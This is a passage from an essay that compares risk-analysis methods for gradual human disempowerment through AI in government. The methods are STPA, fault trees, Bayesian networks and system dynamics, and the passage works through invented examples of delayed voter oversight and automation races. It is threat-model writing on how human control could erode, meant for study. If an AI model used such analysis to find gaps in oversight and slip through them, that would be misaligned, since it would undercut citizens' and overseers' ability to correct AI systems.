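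This describes erosion better than a fault tree does, but it still ends with a trigger, so it fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk better than gradual disempowerment. If citizens' control over the state faded, audits would have to detect the loss without an accident to show what they had missed. The worked example is also much smaller than a society. In it, an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI system to look for bomb threats in online chats.

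In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) likewise found that systems-thinking methods can reveal hazards that tests of an AI model alone may miss, including the gradual erosion of safeguards.

### The old problems come back

Analysts using STPA still have to agree on what counts as disempowerment. Leveson says that any safety effort begins with agreement on the losses to consider, and that the choice of system boundary is arbitrary. A loss such as "citizens can no longer change what the state does" is as vague as any top event in a fault tree.

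The method relieves the difficulty in two ways. Because hazards can be lasting conditions, the analyst can study a weakening loop without deciding exactly when it has failed. The analyst can also easily list losses where preventing one can cause another. Leveson contrasts missiles, where doing nothing is usually safe, with medicines, where a dangerous drug can kill patients and so can the lack of a good one. Her analysis of drug safety therefore starts with both losses. AI in government resembles medicines, since keeping people in every post could mean worse hospitals and slower courts, losses that a fault tree with "people lose influence" at the top has no place for.

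The lack of a single controller is a more serious objection. Ashby's first condition is a goal, and citizens have many incompatible goals. Barrett and colleagues mention Arrow's impossibility theorem, from social choice theory, as a reason why it may be impossible to combine different groups' preferences into one coherent set of safety constraints without giving up some standard of fairness. They also say that their work doesn't fully address systems without a single controller. The economy and culture are such systems, and few people would want anyone to set targets for culture, such as which songs people sing.

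STAMP can represent several controllers and is good at showing how they interfere with one another. Leveson retells a case from a steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stopped working. Neither department repaired it, because each was waiting for the other to do so. Parliament, the courts and the press could likewise each assume that another was watching the government's AI systems. An analyst can look for such gaps by writing down who is responsible for each constraint. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA to map the governance of algorithmic tools, with help from people who know how the tools are designed and used. That is realistic for a benefits office, but an analyst mapping a whole society would be assigning duties to bodies that never agreed to them.

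Even then, the result is a list of unsafe actions and their possible reasons, without cut sets or probabilities. It doesn't show whether losing the power to tax would be enough to disempower citizens if elections still worked, the dispute over the gates in the worked tree. Leveson regards the lack of probabilities as an advantage, because engineers who know enough about a design error to give it a probability should fix it instead. Her argument is persuasive for a badly wired light, but a government can't fix competition between countries just because somebody has identified it.

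The lists also get long. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Leveson's group used STPA to examine a new safety organisation at NASA. They found about 250 risks, while a conventional review by NASA found about 100, all of which were on the longer list. The group found more partly because it included Congress and the White House in its analysis. Leveson couldn't tell whether NASA had overlooked the other risks or had considered and dropped them. To make the list usable, the group sorted it into risks to assess at once, risks to assess later and risks that routine inspections could handle. Sorting the risks is sensible, but it relies on the same kind of expert judgement as the rankings in Stephens's trees for schools.

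STPA could also help an analyst build a fault tree. Leveson says that the search for reasons produces the kind of scenarios a fault tree contains, but with more guidance about where to look. So the analyst could use the control loop to find causes and the tree's gates to work out which combinations are sufficient.

### Degrees and dependence

A *Bayesian network* falls between the fault tree and the feedback loop. It keeps the tree's probabilities but allows each variable more than two levels. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a table for each variable gives the probability of its levels under every combination of its causes. An AND gate is the special case in which the effect has probability one if all its causes are present and zero otherwise. A less rigid table might give weak citizen influence a probability of 0.1 if the state depends heavily on its citizens, 0.4 if it depends on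 them partly and 0.8 if it doesn't depend on them at all.

The network also handles shared causes, and it shows how evidence about one part of society bears on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of an intense race between countries to automate. The chance that the state stops depending on its citizens is 0.5 in a race and 0.1 otherwise, which gives 0.18 overall. The chance that people lose control of the economy is 0.6 in a race and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.20 overall. Now suppose we learn that the state has in fact stopped depending on its citizens. The probability that there is a race rises to

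(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

and the probability that people have lost control of the economy rises to 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.38. It has nearly doubled, although no arrow connects the state to the economy. This suits a slow process well, because the estimate can change each time new evidence arrives.

The drawback is the number of judgements the method requires. A variable with five causes, each at three levels, needs a table with 243 rows. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts among the method's main limitations.

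The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so it has the same trouble with feedback as a fault tree. The usual remedy is to draw a copy of the network for each year. Corporate wealth in 2030 can then influence the law in 2031, which influences wealth in 2032. Each year's copy still has no loops, but wealth and law can influence each other over time.

### Whether the correction arrives in time

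When the loops are the main concern, *system dynamics* is the more natural tool. Jay Forrester developed it in the 1960s to model organisations using ideas from process control. A system dynamics model consists of quantities that build up or drain away, the rates at which they do so, and the delays in between. A *reinforcing* loop amplifies a change, and a *balancing* loop counteracts it.

Leveson's example is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. More prescriptions brought in more money for advertising, which led to more prescriptions in a reinforcing loop. Reports of side effects formed a balancing loop throughout, but it acted too slowly to offset the reinforcing one. Merck announced in March 2000 that patients in a trial had suffered twice as many cardiovascular problems on Vioxx as on an older drug, and argued that the older drug had a protective effect. It didn't withdraw Vioxx until September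 2004.

The same could happen to citizens. In a small invented model, human influence over the state is measured on a scale of 100. Each year, automation removes 6 points and voters restore a quarter of the total loss they can see. If they see the loss immediately, it approaches 24 points without exceeding that level. If their information is two years old, the loss peaks at about 27 points before they bring it down. If it is four years old, the loss reaches 39 points.

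Suppose a loss of more than 35 points is irreversible, because by then nobody in the ministries knows how to do the work. When voters have a four-year delay, the loss passes 35 points in the seventh year, while in the other two cases it never does. The pressure to automate and the voters' determination are the same in all three cases. A fault tree could record the outcome as "people do not notice the loss in time", but it couldn't show that "in time" means somewhere between two and four years.

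Nobody has measured any of these numbers for a real state, and a stronger response or a lower threshold would change the answer. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure, which here is how long citizens take to find out what their government's AI systems have done. A researcher could investigate this in a single ministry.

The choice of method therefore depends on the question. A pre-mortem is best for finding out what people inside an institution know but haven't said. STPA is best for asking who is supposed to correct the institution's course and whether they still can. A fault tree is still the clearest tool for asking which combinations of failures would be enough to cause disempowerment, and what would reliably block them all. A Bayesian network is better for updating a judgement as evidence comes in, and system dynamics is better for judging whether a correction would come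 too late.
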